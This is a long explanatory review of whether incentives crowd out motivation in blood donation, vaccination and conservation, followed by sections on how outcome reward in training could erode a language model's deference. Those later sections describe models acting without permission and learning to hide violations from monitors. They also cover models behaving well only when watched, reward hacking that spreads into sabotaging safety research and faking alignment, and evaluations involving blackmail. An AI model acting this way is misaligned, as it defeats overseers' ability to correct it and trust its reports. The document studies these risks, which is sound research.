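The fall from 43 to 33 percent among all students was not statistically significant. Each room had only about 87 students, and a study would need about 365 per room to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop of that size. The drop among women alone, which Bénabou and Tirole cited, was significant. Most of those who agreed in the charity room gave the money away (20 of 26 women and 9 of 13 men).

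The evidence that women and men respond differently is weaker than the table suggests. Mellström and Johannesson did not hypothesize a sex difference beforehand or design the experiment to test for one. After they adjusted for the students' faculties, both the effect of payment on women and the difference between women and men were significant only at the 10 percent level. With about 50 women in each group, a difference between groups had to reach about 19 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. A true drop of 10 points would have been significant only if chance had nearly doubled it in the sample.

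Mellström and Johannesson think the effect of the charity option is evidence against two explanations. If payment had destroyed the women's intrinsic motivation, the option should have made no difference, since anyone could take the cash and give it to charity later. The idea of an incomplete contract does not explain the result well either, because the option gave students no new information about the examination. Image motivation fits better, because the option lets a donor turn down the money. But when the researchers asked students to explain their decisions, nobody in the cash-only room gave the money as a reason for refusing. The researchers point out that people who care about how they look might not admit it, but the explanation still lacks direct support.

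The experiment tested whether payment would reduce participation on balance, and found that it did among women, if the result holds up. Among men, participation stayed at about a third, which is harder to interpret. SEK 50 may have been too little to interest them, or it may have attracted some men and put off as many others. The researchers also could not follow individual students to see who eventually gave blood. Three-quarters of the people examined at the centre during those sessions came from the experiment. Of everyone approved as a donor in those sessions, 78 percent gave blood within a year, compared with the county's usual 60 percent. This suggests that the students were serious, but the paid ones may still have followed through less often than the unpaid ones.

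### Gifts at working blood drives

Studies of actual blood donations have mostly found that rewards increase them. In 2013, Mario Macis and the economists Nicola Lacetera and Robert Slonim published a review in *Science* of field studies in Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina. According to Macis's summary, 18 of the 19 rewards examined increased donations. They ranged from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work. The exception was a free cholesterol test, although people in earlier surveys had named it among the rewards they would like best.

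University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research* reports that giving donors a paid day off raised annual donations in Italy by 40 percent. But the Italian government also had to fund days off for everyone who would have donated anyway. According to IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a research review from about 2016, the extra blood was probably not worth the cost, though most other rewards are good value.

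The largest body of evidence comes from the American Red Cross. In *Will There Be Blood?*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012) analysed nearly 14,000 blood drives and ran a field experiment. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them more. But a substantial part of the increase came from donors who skipped a nearby drive without rewards to attend one that offered them.

Suppose a drive usually collects 30 units of blood and a gift card raises this to 40. If four of the ten extra donors would otherwise have gone to a drive in the next town, the region gains only six units. Donors may also wait for a date with a reward, according to IZA World of Labor. A study of one drive on one day would therefore exaggerate the benefit. It could also miss part of the benefit, because people who know about a reward seem to tell others, who then come too. These shifts in where and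 when people donate are not crowding out, because the donors still give blood.

For most of the rewards they cover, these studies rule out a net decrease, on average, in the behavior being rewarded. They cannot test whether crowding out weakened the response, because they have no benchmark for how large it would otherwise have been. Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues found in *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives* that only the more valuable rewards increased donations in Argentina. The less valuable ones may have been too small to matter, or they may have reduced goodwill.

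The field studies also offered different rewards from the Gothenburg experiment. Most of the field rewards were gifts, and donors usually received them for turning up, whether or not they gave blood. Macis suggests that people see such gifts as tokens of appreciation. This is consistent with the norm view, since a T-shirt need not turn a donation into a sale. The field results are therefore not a failed replication of the Gothenburg experiment, which offered cash to students who were new to donating.

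The same difference limits the evidence on safety. Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?* quotes the 2013 review as finding no effect on blood safety for the 15 rewards with safety data. The Red Cross rewards did not raise the share of donors who were ineligible, and the Argentine rewards did not make the blood less usable. But unlike Titmuss's paid donors, someone who gets a gift card just for turning up has no reason to lie about an illness, so these results support rewards for attendance much more than cash for each unit of blood. They also date from 2013 or earlier and rely partly on screening tests that, as Macis notes, many poor countries lacked.

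### Donations after the reward ends

Lorenz Goette, who had studied Swiss volunteers with Frey, later tested rewards on blood donors with Stutzer. *Blood Donations and Incentives* reports their three-month experiment with more than 10,000 previous donors. Lottery tickets increased donations, particularly among less motivated donors. Donations did not fall after the experiment, which is evidence against a shortfall once rewards end, as Deci had found with puzzles.

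IZA World of Labor reports that in studies that followed donors after a reward ended, donors gave no less than they had before it began. This is a weaker test than a comparison with people who never had the reward, because a general rise in donations could hide a drop caused by the reward. The review also cites a programme in rural India, where monitoring teachers and paying them for attendance reduced absenteeism during the programme and afterwards. Because the programme combined monitoring with pay, the money may have contributed little to the lasting improvement.

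One exception is *Rewarding Altruism?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2011), which reports that people who received a surprise reward were later less likely to donate than people who received none. A change in timing does not explain this, because donors could not have moved a donation earlier to collect a reward they did not know about. Overjustification and cognitive evaluation theory do not explain it either, since both predict that a surprise reward does no harm. The donors may have been waiting for another gift, or felt let down when the next drive offered nothing. However, the same three economists' 2013 review in *Science* reported no effects on donations after rewards ended.

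### Paying Swedes to get vaccinated

Vaccination is less purely a civic duty than giving blood, because it also protects the person vaccinated. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, critics warned that paying people to get vaccinated would crowd out their wish to protect others or make the vaccine look dangerous.

Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, tested how payment affects vaccination among 8,286 Swedes aged 18 to 49. Between May and July 2021, as each age group became eligible, they offered 1,131 randomly chosen people SEK 200 (about $24) to get a first dose within 30 days. They used national health records to check who had been vaccinated. In the control group of 2,778 people, 71.6 percent got a dose within 30 days, and the payment raised this rate by 4.2 percentage points.

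The payment increased vaccination, which is clear evidence that any crowding out was too small to lower uptake overall. The increase was similar across income and education groups. It was still there after 50 days, so the payment did more than bring vaccinations forward by a week or two. Appeals without money, such as asking people to list four others who would benefit, had no significant effect on vaccination.

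Like the blood studies, the trial did not test for a weaker response. About 28 percent of the control group remained unvaccinated after 30 days, and the payment persuaded roughly one in seven of the people who would otherwise have remained unvaccinated. Most of the money went to people who would have been vaccinated anyway. A government would have to make about 18 payments, or SEK 3,600, for each extra vaccination, although Campos-Mercade and colleagues point out that this is a transfer from the government to citizens rather than a loss to society.

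Results elsewhere have been less uniform. *Use of financial incentives to increase adult vaccination coverage* found increases of 4.2 to 9 percent across six studies of COVID-19 vaccination, though four of them measured only intentions. *The Influence of Financial Incentives on Vaccination Hesitancy* (2025), a review of 19 articles, found that responses varied between countries and varied widely within the United States.

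### Later doses, morals and trust

Campos-Mercade and colleagues had warned that people paid for one dose might refuse the next one without pay. The same six researchers tested for this in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues, 2023). They compared people who had been offered payment with 3,888 who had not. Health records showed whether each person took the unpaid second dose. In January 2022, 3,238 answered a survey about their attitudes, and in June, 2,706 reported whether they had taken a third dose.

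The table gives some of the results in standard deviations. A negative number means that the offer did harm.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Took the unpaid second dose | 0.055 | −0.010 to 0.120 |
| Took the third dose | −0.007 | −0.097 to 0.083 |
| Gave blood in the previous five months | −0.021 | −0.106 to 0.063 |
| Felt a moral duty to be vaccinated | 0.001 | −0.084 to 0.086 |
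| Thought the vaccines safe and effective | −0.030 | −0.116 to 0.057 |
| Trusted those providing the vaccines | 0.004 | −0.082 to 0.090 |
| Did not feel forced | −0.011 | −0.096 to 0.074 |

Schneider and colleagues conclude that they can rule out even small harms, which they define as 0.2 standard deviations or more. But at a vaccination rate of 72 percent, 0.2 standard deviations is about 9 percentage points, more than twice the increase from the payment. The confidence intervals set tighter limits. If about 85 percent took the second dose, the interval excludes a loss of more than about half a percentage point. If three-quarters took the third dose, though, the interval still includes a loss of about 4 points, which would match the original gain.

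The offer brought in extra people for the first dose, and some of them would return for the second, which could hide a drop in second doses among people who would have come without payment. So the researchers looked only at people who had taken a first dose, and again found no harm (0.049). The extra recruits were probably less keen than the rest, which should have lowered that estimate. There is therefore little sign of a shortfall at the second dose, although *Use of financial incentives to increase adult vaccination coverage* mentions another study in which payment increased first doses but made no difference to how many people completed the course.

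The survey tested the explanations for crowding out more directly than most field trials do. People paid for vaccination did not feel less obliged to get it, contrary to the norm explanation. Payment also hardly changed how safe they thought the vaccine was, although the information explanation predicts that an offer of money should make it seem risky. But people may not expect researchers running a study to know something alarming about a vaccine. The researchers therefore ran a separate experiment with 1,001 Swedes, telling some that researchers had helped to run the payment programme and others that the national health agency had. The two groups' answers about safety, morals and further doses did not differ detectably.

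Sandel worries that paying for one duty could weaken others. The blood donation figures show no such effect, though five months is a short time for a habit to weaken and people received only one payment.

In the United States, many people had never heard of their state's vaccine lotteries and gift cards, so the researchers could test the effect of telling them. They told half of 3,062 residents of 12 states about their own state's programme, then asked both halves about their attitudes some five days later in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those told about the programme were no less willing to have another dose, felt no less morally obliged, and trusted their state government about as much as the others did. These survey answers are weaker evidence about behaviour than the Swedish health records.

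### Paying land users to conserve

Governments and charities also pay farmers, herders and fishers to protect forests, pastures and fish stocks, an arrangement called payments for ecosystem services. These programmes often run out of money, so it matters whether people who once protected a forest for its own sake will still do so after the payments stop.

Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, pooled "lab-in-the-field" experiments on this question with 2,894 people who use natural resources in real life. In such experiments, researchers take a laboratory game to the people they want to study, as Cárdenas did with Colombian villagers. The players made 44,540 decisions, about 15 each, on how much to conserve in the game.

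While the payments lasted, they increased conservation on average. They worked better when local users benefited from conserving than when outsiders did. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's model implies the opposite if players cared more about their neighbours than about strangers, because there would have been more motivation to crowd out. But conserving for neighbours also protects one's own livelihood, which may have made the payment easier to act on.

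After the payments ended, the researchers found no crowding out of conservation on average, and it made no systematic difference whether the benefits had gone to locals or to outsiders. The pooled experiments are therefore evidence against payments reducing conservation overall, either while they are being made or afterwards. They do not rule out that crowding out made the payments less effective.

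Vorlaufer and colleagues warn that doubts about the experiments' methods limit how far the findings apply. A game usually lasts a few hours, whereas a real contract can last for years. A farmer whose payments stop may have to decide whether to clear land worth a year's income, with neighbours watching. Researchers could test whether the findings hold for real contracts by offering them to randomly chosen villages, then monitoring forests by satellite for several years after the last payment, both there and in villages that never had a contract.

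### Hypothetical offers, small samples and single payments

Some evidence of crowding out, like that from the Swiss siting survey, comes from hypothetical offers. Mellström and Johannesson report that in 1973 Ireland and Koch asked a class of economics students whether they would give blood at various prices. Fewer were willing at the lowest price than for free. This could be crowding out, or, as in the Swiss survey, the students may only have wanted to avoid appearing greedy.

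Asking people about hypothetical payments can make payments seem ineffective as well as harmful. Sprengholz, Henkel and Betsch (2022), in *Payments and freedoms*, asked 782 unvaccinated Germans in April 2021 whether they would be vaccinated for sums up to €10,000. Willingness rose significantly only at €3,250 or more, over 150 times the payment that worked in Sweden. The two groups differed, since the Swedish trial included people who had always meant to be vaccinated and may only have needed a push. Still, a government that relied on the German answers would have rejected a payment like the Swedish one as ineffective.

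Stated intentions predict behavior more accurately when the offer is real. In the Swedish trial, the payment raised the share who intended to be vaccinated by 3.9 percentage points and the share who were vaccinated by 4.0, before adjustment. In each group, the share who intended to be vaccinated was about 12 points higher than the share who were. One of the unpaid appeals, which asked people to write down arguments for vaccination, raised intentions by 2.7 points but did not significantly increase vaccinations.

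Macis suggests that people in field trials also worry less about their image, because they don't know a researcher is watching. This may explain part of the contrast with the Gothenburg study, where an ethics committee required the researchers to announce that the study was about blood donation. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Swedes in the vaccination trial knew they were in a study and payment still increased vaccination.

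Small experiments do not always favour crowding out: Macis describes one from 1985, with 80 students, in which rewards had a large positive effect. As with the experiments on puzzles, small samples and selective publication can exaggerate an effect in either direction. This may explain why the Gothenburg women's result is so much larger than anything in the Red Cross data, even if payment did put some of the women off.

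Most large trials offer a reward only once or for a short time, a weakness that behaviourists also saw in the early experiments on rewards. People may take a single payment as a gesture but come to expect a monthly one, so that its withdrawal feels like a pay cut. Repetition could also help, if it turns new donors into regular ones. The Italian day off seems to keep working, but because it is permanent, it cannot show what happens when a reward is withdrawn. IZA World of Labor lists the effect of repeated rewards among the open questions.

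### Opposite responses behind an average

Opposite responses to a payment can cancel out in the average, as in Teixeira's experiment on fines. Suppose a town has 100 regular donors, of whom 60 give blood in a given month, and 100 other residents, of whom 10 do. After a cash offer, 50 regulars and 20 other residents give. The total is still 70, so a trial that counts only donations would show no effect. If the cash then ends, the 10 new donors may stop at once while the 10 regulars who stopped giving stay away, and the total falls to 60.

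Macis reports that in a 1973 experiment by Upton, compensation made people who had never given blood more likely to donate, and previous donors less likely. He cautions that Upton mentioned compensation while recruiting, which may have affected who signed up. Goette and Stutzer similarly found that lottery tickets worked best on less motivated donors, but their results do not suggest that the tickets drove keen donors away.

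Schneider and colleagues found that answers were not more spread out among people who had been offered money. One would expect a wider spread if the offer made some people more public-spirited and others less. This check works for attitudes measured on a scale, but not for whether someone took a second dose, because the spread of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on the share of people who said yes. In the invented town, 70 of 200 people give blood with or without the offer, so the spread is the same in both cases.

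For vaccination and blood donation, researchers therefore have to group people by what they did or thought before the offer. Schneider and colleagues also did this, and found no consistent harm among people who had been favourable to vaccines, who had the most motivation to lose. Conservation games with unpaid rounds before and after the paid ones allow a finer check, because researchers can compare the same player's choices across rounds.

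## How outcome reward could displace trained deference in language models

Before anyone offered to pay them, the people in the blood, vaccination and conservation trials already had reasons to act well. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, may present a similar problem. Developers train them to follow instructions, stay within limits, and accept correction or shutdown, a learned disposition called trained deference. Developers also use outcome reward, a training signal that scores a model on whether a task succeeded, regardless of how. If breaking a limit helps the task succeed, outcome reward could weaken the deference.

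### How developers train deference

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a text into probabilities for the next word. Training changes the weights a little at a time. It begins with ordinary text, from which the model learns to continue a document, but this does not reliably teach it to ask before deleting someone's files.

Developers can teach a language model deference with examples, such as a conversation in which an assistant asks the user before deleting anything. Training on these examples adjusts the model's weights so that similar responses become more probable.

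Developers can also use preference feedback. People compare responses, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026, *Alignment by Socialization*). They then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. If people prefer the assistant that asks first, asking becomes more likely.

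A third method uses written principles. A developer may rank instructions so that its own rules override a user's request. Constitutional AI uses principles to revise and judge a model's responses, and the judgements then serve as training feedback. Brennan and colleagues point out that a written instruction becomes a prohibition only if the model's probability of breaking it is zero, which writing the rule down does not ensure.

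Outcome reward, like all three methods, works by changing the weights. For example, the model tries to repair a program, and an automatic checker runs tests on it. If the program passes, training makes the steps the model took more probable. *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment* dates the growth of training beyond imitation from mid-2024, when companies wanted more capable models than imitating human text had given them.

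Deference training does not always come before training on outcome reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. Outcome reward cannot displace deference that a model has not yet learned, though it could make deference harder to teach.

### A case with two options

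Suppose a coding assistant can either ask permission before changing a shared file or go ahead without it. If it asks, the task succeeds 60 percent of the time, because sometimes nobody answers before time runs out. If it goes ahead, the task succeeds 80 percent of the time. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Let p be the current probability that the model proceeds without permission. Its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when the model is equally likely to ask or proceed, and negative when it usually asks. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the log-odds by

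α(R − b)(1 − p) if the model proceeded, or −α(R − b)p if it asked.

Here R is the reward, b is an estimate of the average reward, and α is the step size. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) gives the rule for any number of options. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) shows that, without b, such updates on average follow the slope of expected reward upward.

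The model proceeds with probability p and asks with probability 1 − p, so the expected change is

α[p(1 − p)(0.8 − b) − (1 − p)p(0.6 − b)] = α × p(1 − p) × 0.2.

The estimate b cancels out, leaving only the gap between the two success rates. In 100 attempts with p at 10 percent and b at zero, the model would proceed 10 times and might succeed in 8. Each success raises the log-odds by 0.9α, for a total of 7.2α. The model would ask the other 90 times and might succeed in 54, and each of these successes lowers the log-odds by 0.1α, for a total of 5.4α. The net change is 1.8α towards proceeding, even though most of the rewards came when the model asked.

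The factor p(1 − p) is small when the model almost always asks, because training can reward only what the model tries. With α at 0.1, and ignoring random variation, the model takes about 660 attempts to go from proceeding 10 percent of the time to proceeding half the time. Starting from 1 percent, it takes about 5,400, and from 0.1 percent, about 50,600. Firmly trained deference therefore lasts much longer, but it isn't permanent in this calculation. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point more generally, and describes controlling what a model tries as a neglected way to make it safer.

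Outcome reward could also strengthen deference if asking led to success more often than proceeding without asking. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) similarly argues that outcome training can in principle discourage harmful steps, since a step that makes success less likely receives less reward on average.

### A penalty as a price

Now suppose an overseer catches the model with probability q each time it proceeds without permission, and subtracts a penalty c from its reward. The expected change becomes

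α × p(1 − p) × (0.2 − qc).

Training pushes the model back towards asking only if qc is greater than 0.2. An overseer who catches one violation in ten therefore needs a penalty above 2, which is twice the reward for success. A penalty of 1 would reduce the gap in expected reward to 0.1, so the model would move half as fast towards proceeding but would still end up proceeding. If the harshest available penalty is to withhold the reward for success, the overseer has to catch more than a quarter of violations, because only then is 0.8(1 − q) less than 0.6.

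A penalty below the threshold therefore works as a price. *Alignment as equilibrium design* makes a related comparison with the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. The paper applies Becker's model "operationally rather than psychologically", meaning that training reinforces whatever behavior earns reward, and the language model doesn't have to weigh gains against risks itself.

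A penalty that is large enough for one task may be too small for a more valuable one. Brennan and colleagues consider a designer who gives fixed weights to completing a task and to following a rule. If the resulting policy responds to the task's value at all, a valuable enough task will make it break the rule more often than not, even where people never reward a violation. In their numerical example, where the rule's stakes are 2.5, this happens when the task's stakes exceed 3.4. They add that a reward model learned from people can make a different trade-off in each situation, so not all rewards that combine the task and the rule into a single score have this weakness.

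Developers often limit the drift with a penalty for departing from an earlier, trusted version of the model. A formula that Brennan and colleagues give for preference feedback shows where training would settle in the two-option case:

new log-odds = earlier log-odds + γ(0.2 − qc),

where γ measures how strongly training pursues reward relative to staying close to the earlier version. Suppose the earlier model proceeded 1 percent of the time and nobody punishes violations. With γ at 10, it ends up proceeding 7 percent of the time, and with γ at 50, more than 99 percent. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue on theoretical grounds that this safeguard becomes unreliable for advanced agents when the earlier version only predicts what a trusted agent would do.

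All of this is a price effect. The calculation includes success rates and penalties, but no sense of duty that the reward could weaken. The multitask problem in economics is a closer parallel than crowding out. Brennan and colleagues cite Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who showed that paying strongly for one measurable task can draw effort away from others. A teacher paid by test results may spend less time on art even if they care about it as much as before.

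Showing crowding out would require further evidence. One sign would be a penalty that increased violations, as the fine increased lateness in Haifa, because in the calculation a penalty can only slow or reverse the drift. Another would be more violations in situations where breaking the rule earns no extra reward. On average, training in those situations pushes the model in neither direction, so the increase must have spread from other situations.

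### How deference could weaken

With only two options, training favours breaking a rule because this helps the task succeed. A third option makes the effect of penalties harder to see. Suppose the model can also proceed and hide what it did, which succeeds 75 percent of the time and is never caught. A penalty of 5 with a one in ten chance of detection cuts the expected reward for proceeding openly to 0.3. Asking still earns 0.6, but hiding earns 0.75, so training favours hiding. An overseer who counted only detected violations would think the penalty had worked.

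*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that penalties are generally likely to teach a model to hide violations, because no overseer catches everything. Training then always rewards not getting caught, but only sometimes rewards following the rule. An increase in hidden violations after a penalty is not clear evidence of crowding out, because the penalty has made hiding a violation more rewarding than committing it openly.

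Deference could also fade through disuse. Suppose later training consists of mathematics problems, where the model never needs permission. Acting without permission earns no reward, but the updates that improve the model's mathematics may also change weights that asking for permission depends on. *Gradient Coupling* describes this kind of interference between similar examples in models that carry out long tasks. The forgetting is a side effect of learning something else, just as someone who takes a well-paid job abroad may forget her school French even though the salary has not weakened her reasons for speaking it.

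How long a model keeps deferring depends partly on how much of its earlier experience it retains. Brennan and colleagues analyse training that rewards breaking the rule at every opportunity, which is a harder case than disuse. They compare two idealised learners. One counts all its experience equally, so after 1,000 lessons in keeping the rule, it needs 1,000 contrary lessons before it breaks the rule half the time. The other moves a tenth of the way towards each new lesson and needs at most seven contrary lessons, however long its earlier training. Small neural networks, much simpler than language models, also kept to the rule longer when training replayed their earlier experience.

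The first violation comes much sooner than the halfway point. For the learner with 1,000 lessons in keeping the rule, a violation is more likely than not by the 37th contrary lesson, or by the fourth if 100 copies are running at once. These figures assume the model must choose between completing the task and keeping the rule. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out asking for clarification and deferring to a person, so their result applies to deference only if asking counts as keeping the rule.

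Finally, rewards could change how the model interprets a rule. A model trained on examples of an assistant asking permission could learn either that permission matters or that asking is a polite formality. If proceeding without permission keeps earning rewards, training may strengthen the second interpretation, and the model may then treat other rules as formalities too.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives a reason to expect that outcome reward could displace trained deference. It uses "motivations" to mean features inside a model that shape the character it plays, and does not claim that the model feels desire. Several motivations can lead to the same rewarded action, so the reward alone does not determine which of them training strengthens. Later reinforcement learning may also change the character that developers chose earlier. An Anthropic study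 described in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* provides some support. In that study, telling a model during training that a shortcut was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, stopped wider misconduct from developing.

An invented example shows how far such a change could spread. Suppose that in a second situation, asking and proceeding both succeed 80 percent of the time, and the model proceeds without permission 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that half of any change in log-odds in the first situation carries over to the second. If training raises the probability of proceeding from 10 to 90 percent in the first, it rises from 10 to 50 percent in the second. Reward in the second situation wouldn't reverse this increase, because both options succeed equally often. But the change could spread simply because the model treats the two situations as similar,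 without any change in how it interprets the rule.

The mechanisms can operate together, but they imply different results in an experiment:

| Mechanism | Where violations should increase | Effect of mixing the old deference examples into later training | Effect of telling the model in training that breaking the rule is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct trade-off | Where breaking the rule helps the task succeed | Slows the increase, but may not stop it | Little effect while the reward stays the same |
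| Forgetting through disuse | Wherever the model has stopped practising the rule | Should largely prevent it | None, since the later tasks do not involve the rule |
| Changed interpretation | Also where breaking a rule earns nothing | Uncertain, as the model may treat the examples as a special case | Should reduce the spread to other situations |

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

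A model that learned to ask permission through preference feedback learned it from a reward. The human cases are different, because parents in Haifa had some consideration for the teachers before anyone fined them, and the nursery-school children liked drawing before anyone offered a certificate. When outcome reward later weakens the model's habit of asking, one reward has partly undone the effect of another. Behaviourists would expect this without appealing to intrinsic or norm-based motivation.

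Trained deference may not involve any motive that outcome reward could crowd out. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers a worst case in which alignment training only teaches a model to say the right things. The model would then stop politely asking for permission as soon as other behavior earned more reward.

Outcome reward also changes a model's behaviour by changing its weights, whether or not the model has any information about the reward. A fine, by contrast, can influence parents only if they know about it, and the explanations based on norms, information and overjustification all depend on how people interpret an incentive. A model that never sees its score cannot interpret it as a price or a sign of distrust.

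Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a model trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily learn to pursue reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the processes that led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so training gives it no particular reason to seize the button. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward.

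Critics reply that this overlooks flawed grading. Whenever a checker gives a high score to bad work, a model that aims at the score will do better than one that aims at the task, so training should favour the first. Turner answers that selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies it in training. Evolution selected for reproduction, for example, but people mostly pursue other things. The critics consider people weak evidence about models, since human goals may have sources other than learning from reward.

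Language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. In a 2025 note, Turner accepts that a model could therefore have thoughts about reward early on, and that training could strengthen them. Højmark and colleagues found that, as reinforcement learning went on, the o3 versions responded more to what they had learned about a grader's preferences. But their measure does not distinguish pursuing the grader's approval for its own sake from pursuing it as a means to something else, so the finding does not refute Turner's narrower claim.

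If Turner is right, direct trade-offs and forgetting can still weaken deference, because neither requires the model to want or notice a reward. Training could also change how the model interprets rules, but it would do so by altering the weights, whereas the Haifa parents drew conclusions from a notice on a board. A model that represents its grader could be closer to the parents' situation, because it could act on a belief about what the grader tolerates.

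The final difference is that a price effect can outlast the reward in a model. In Haifa, lateness stayed high after the fine ended, which a price effect could not explain. But a model's weights keep the values they had when training ended. *Two notions of a goal* contrasts agents that stop learning when training ends with people, who go on learning while they act. If a price effect alone raised the probability of proceeding without permission to 90 percent during training, the probability would stay at 90 percent in the same situation once the model is in use.

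More training without an incentive to proceed would not necessarily restore the old behaviour. If asking and proceeding now succeed equally often, the expected change in the log-odds of proceeding is zero, so on average the language model keeps its current behaviour. In the simple learning model that Bardach and Murayama build on, by contrast, the value of a puzzle returns to its old level after payment ends. A change that persists after the incentive is removed is therefore evidence of more than a price effect in people, but not in a language model.

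### What defenders of the comparison can still claim

Defenders can reply that people also learn their norms, partly from praise and punishment. A child who helps at home because her parents once praised her for it may feel a real duty to help, and payment could weaken that duty. Likewise, a model's deference need not be shallow just because training produced it. Defenders need only claim that some feature of the model makes it keep to limits across many situations, and that outcome reward weakens this feature even in situations where breaking limits earns no reward. They do not have to claim that the model feels anything.

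A reward or penalty may also replace one motive with another without making behaviour worse. Atiq, in *Why Motives Matter*, discusses this in law, where fear of a sanction can take the place of civic duty. Suppose a model at first asks permission 95 percent of the time, whether or not anyone is checking. After training with penalties, it still asks 95 percent of the time when its situation resembles a monitored one, but only 40 percent of the time otherwise. A monitored test would show no change, even though the model's good conduct now depends on the monitoring.

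Displacement of trained deference matters most for actions that nobody can check. A commenter on *Alignment as equilibrium design* argues that well-designed rewards are enough only when a reliable process can judge the model's answers. Otherwise, developers depend on how the model's training generalises, which the commenter compares to moral character.

*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests training a model to want a high score on its current task. This would give the model a relatively harmless motive for reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. When the model is in use, developers would tell it that it already has the maximum score, to satisfy that desire. People who think incentives affect models as they affect humans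 would expect the desire for a high score to weaken the model's other reasons for keeping to its limits. If it did, satisfying the desire would not restore those reasons.

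## What experiments on language models show about rewards and deference

Researchers can promise a language model a reward in its prompt, such as money for each correct answer, or they can reward it during training, which changes its weights. A promise in a prompt doesn't change the weights, and its effect ends with the conversation. Experiments with such promises can therefore test whether a model responds to the mention of money as people do, but not whether outcome reward displaces trained deference.

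### Incentives described in a prompt

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudokus. They told the models in one version of the prompt that there was no pay, and in another they promised $0.50 for each correct answer. The models got 68.1 percent of answers right without the promise and 68.6 percent with it. When they were also told to act as human participants, they got 68.6 percent right with or without the promise.

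Each of these figures comes from 3,680 answers. Judging by the standard errors, the promise could have lowered accuracy by at most about 1 point or raised it by at most about 2. Several p-values in the paper are above 1, which is impossible, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Some tasks left little room for change. For example, every model could already add the numbers without a mistake.

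A model can write a longer or shorter answer, so the explanation Belotti and colleagues give for the result is too strong. They say that a model has no effort to hold back, because each prompt sets off a fixed computation. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model that a task was pointless made its answers shorter and worse. They also asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate their motivation to do each of about 1,300 tasks. A promised reward of $1,000 raised the ratings and made models more likely to choose that task over another, but its effect on the quality of the work varied by model.

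Neither experiment tests for crowding out. A model that picks a task more often while money is on offer shows something like a price effect. A test in Deci's style would promise payment for a task early in a conversation, withdraw it, and then let the model choose among several tasks. It would compare those choices with the model's choices in a conversation where nobody had mentioned money. Nahum and colleagues ran each promise in a separate session, so they never tested what happens after a payment ends.

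Even a clear result from such a test would be hard to interpret, because models learn from human text that includes many retellings of the Haifa study. A model that predicts fined parents will come later may only be repeating the study's finding. It may also imitate a paid worker who loses interest, because stories and textbooks contain such workers.

The motivation ratings that Nahum and colleagues collected from models follow human expectations fairly closely. They asked 162 people how motivated a typical human would be to do 60 of the tasks, and the answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the models' ratings. The models even reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which people thought would motivate humans but not models. The ratings partly predicted which tasks a model chose and how well it did them, so they carry some information. But training text that links boredom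 with careless work could produce both the low rating and the poor answer.

### Reward hacking that spreads to other behaviour

The evidence from training is mostly about reward hacking. The best-known experiment is in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or through documents written for this purpose and added to its training data. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training, and cheating on these tasks earned reward.

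The model learned to cheat on coding tests and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. It sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people, and pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training in one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov describe the effect as strong and consistent across all six of Anthropic's evaluations.

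Nobody had rewarded the sabotage, so a direct trade-off cannot explain it.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) built a smaller version of the experiment that others can repeat. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and 103 programming problems with faulty tests. An honest solution failed these tests, so only cheating earned a reward. The prompt mentioned some ways to cheat. They repeated the training five times and also trained models on a version with the loopholes closed.

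They then gave each model a misalignment score, the average of ten measures. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor that tried to draw out bad behaviour. The ninth tested whether the model would use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system for detecting misaligned AI. The tenth tested whether it would frame a colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the company to give AI a larger role.

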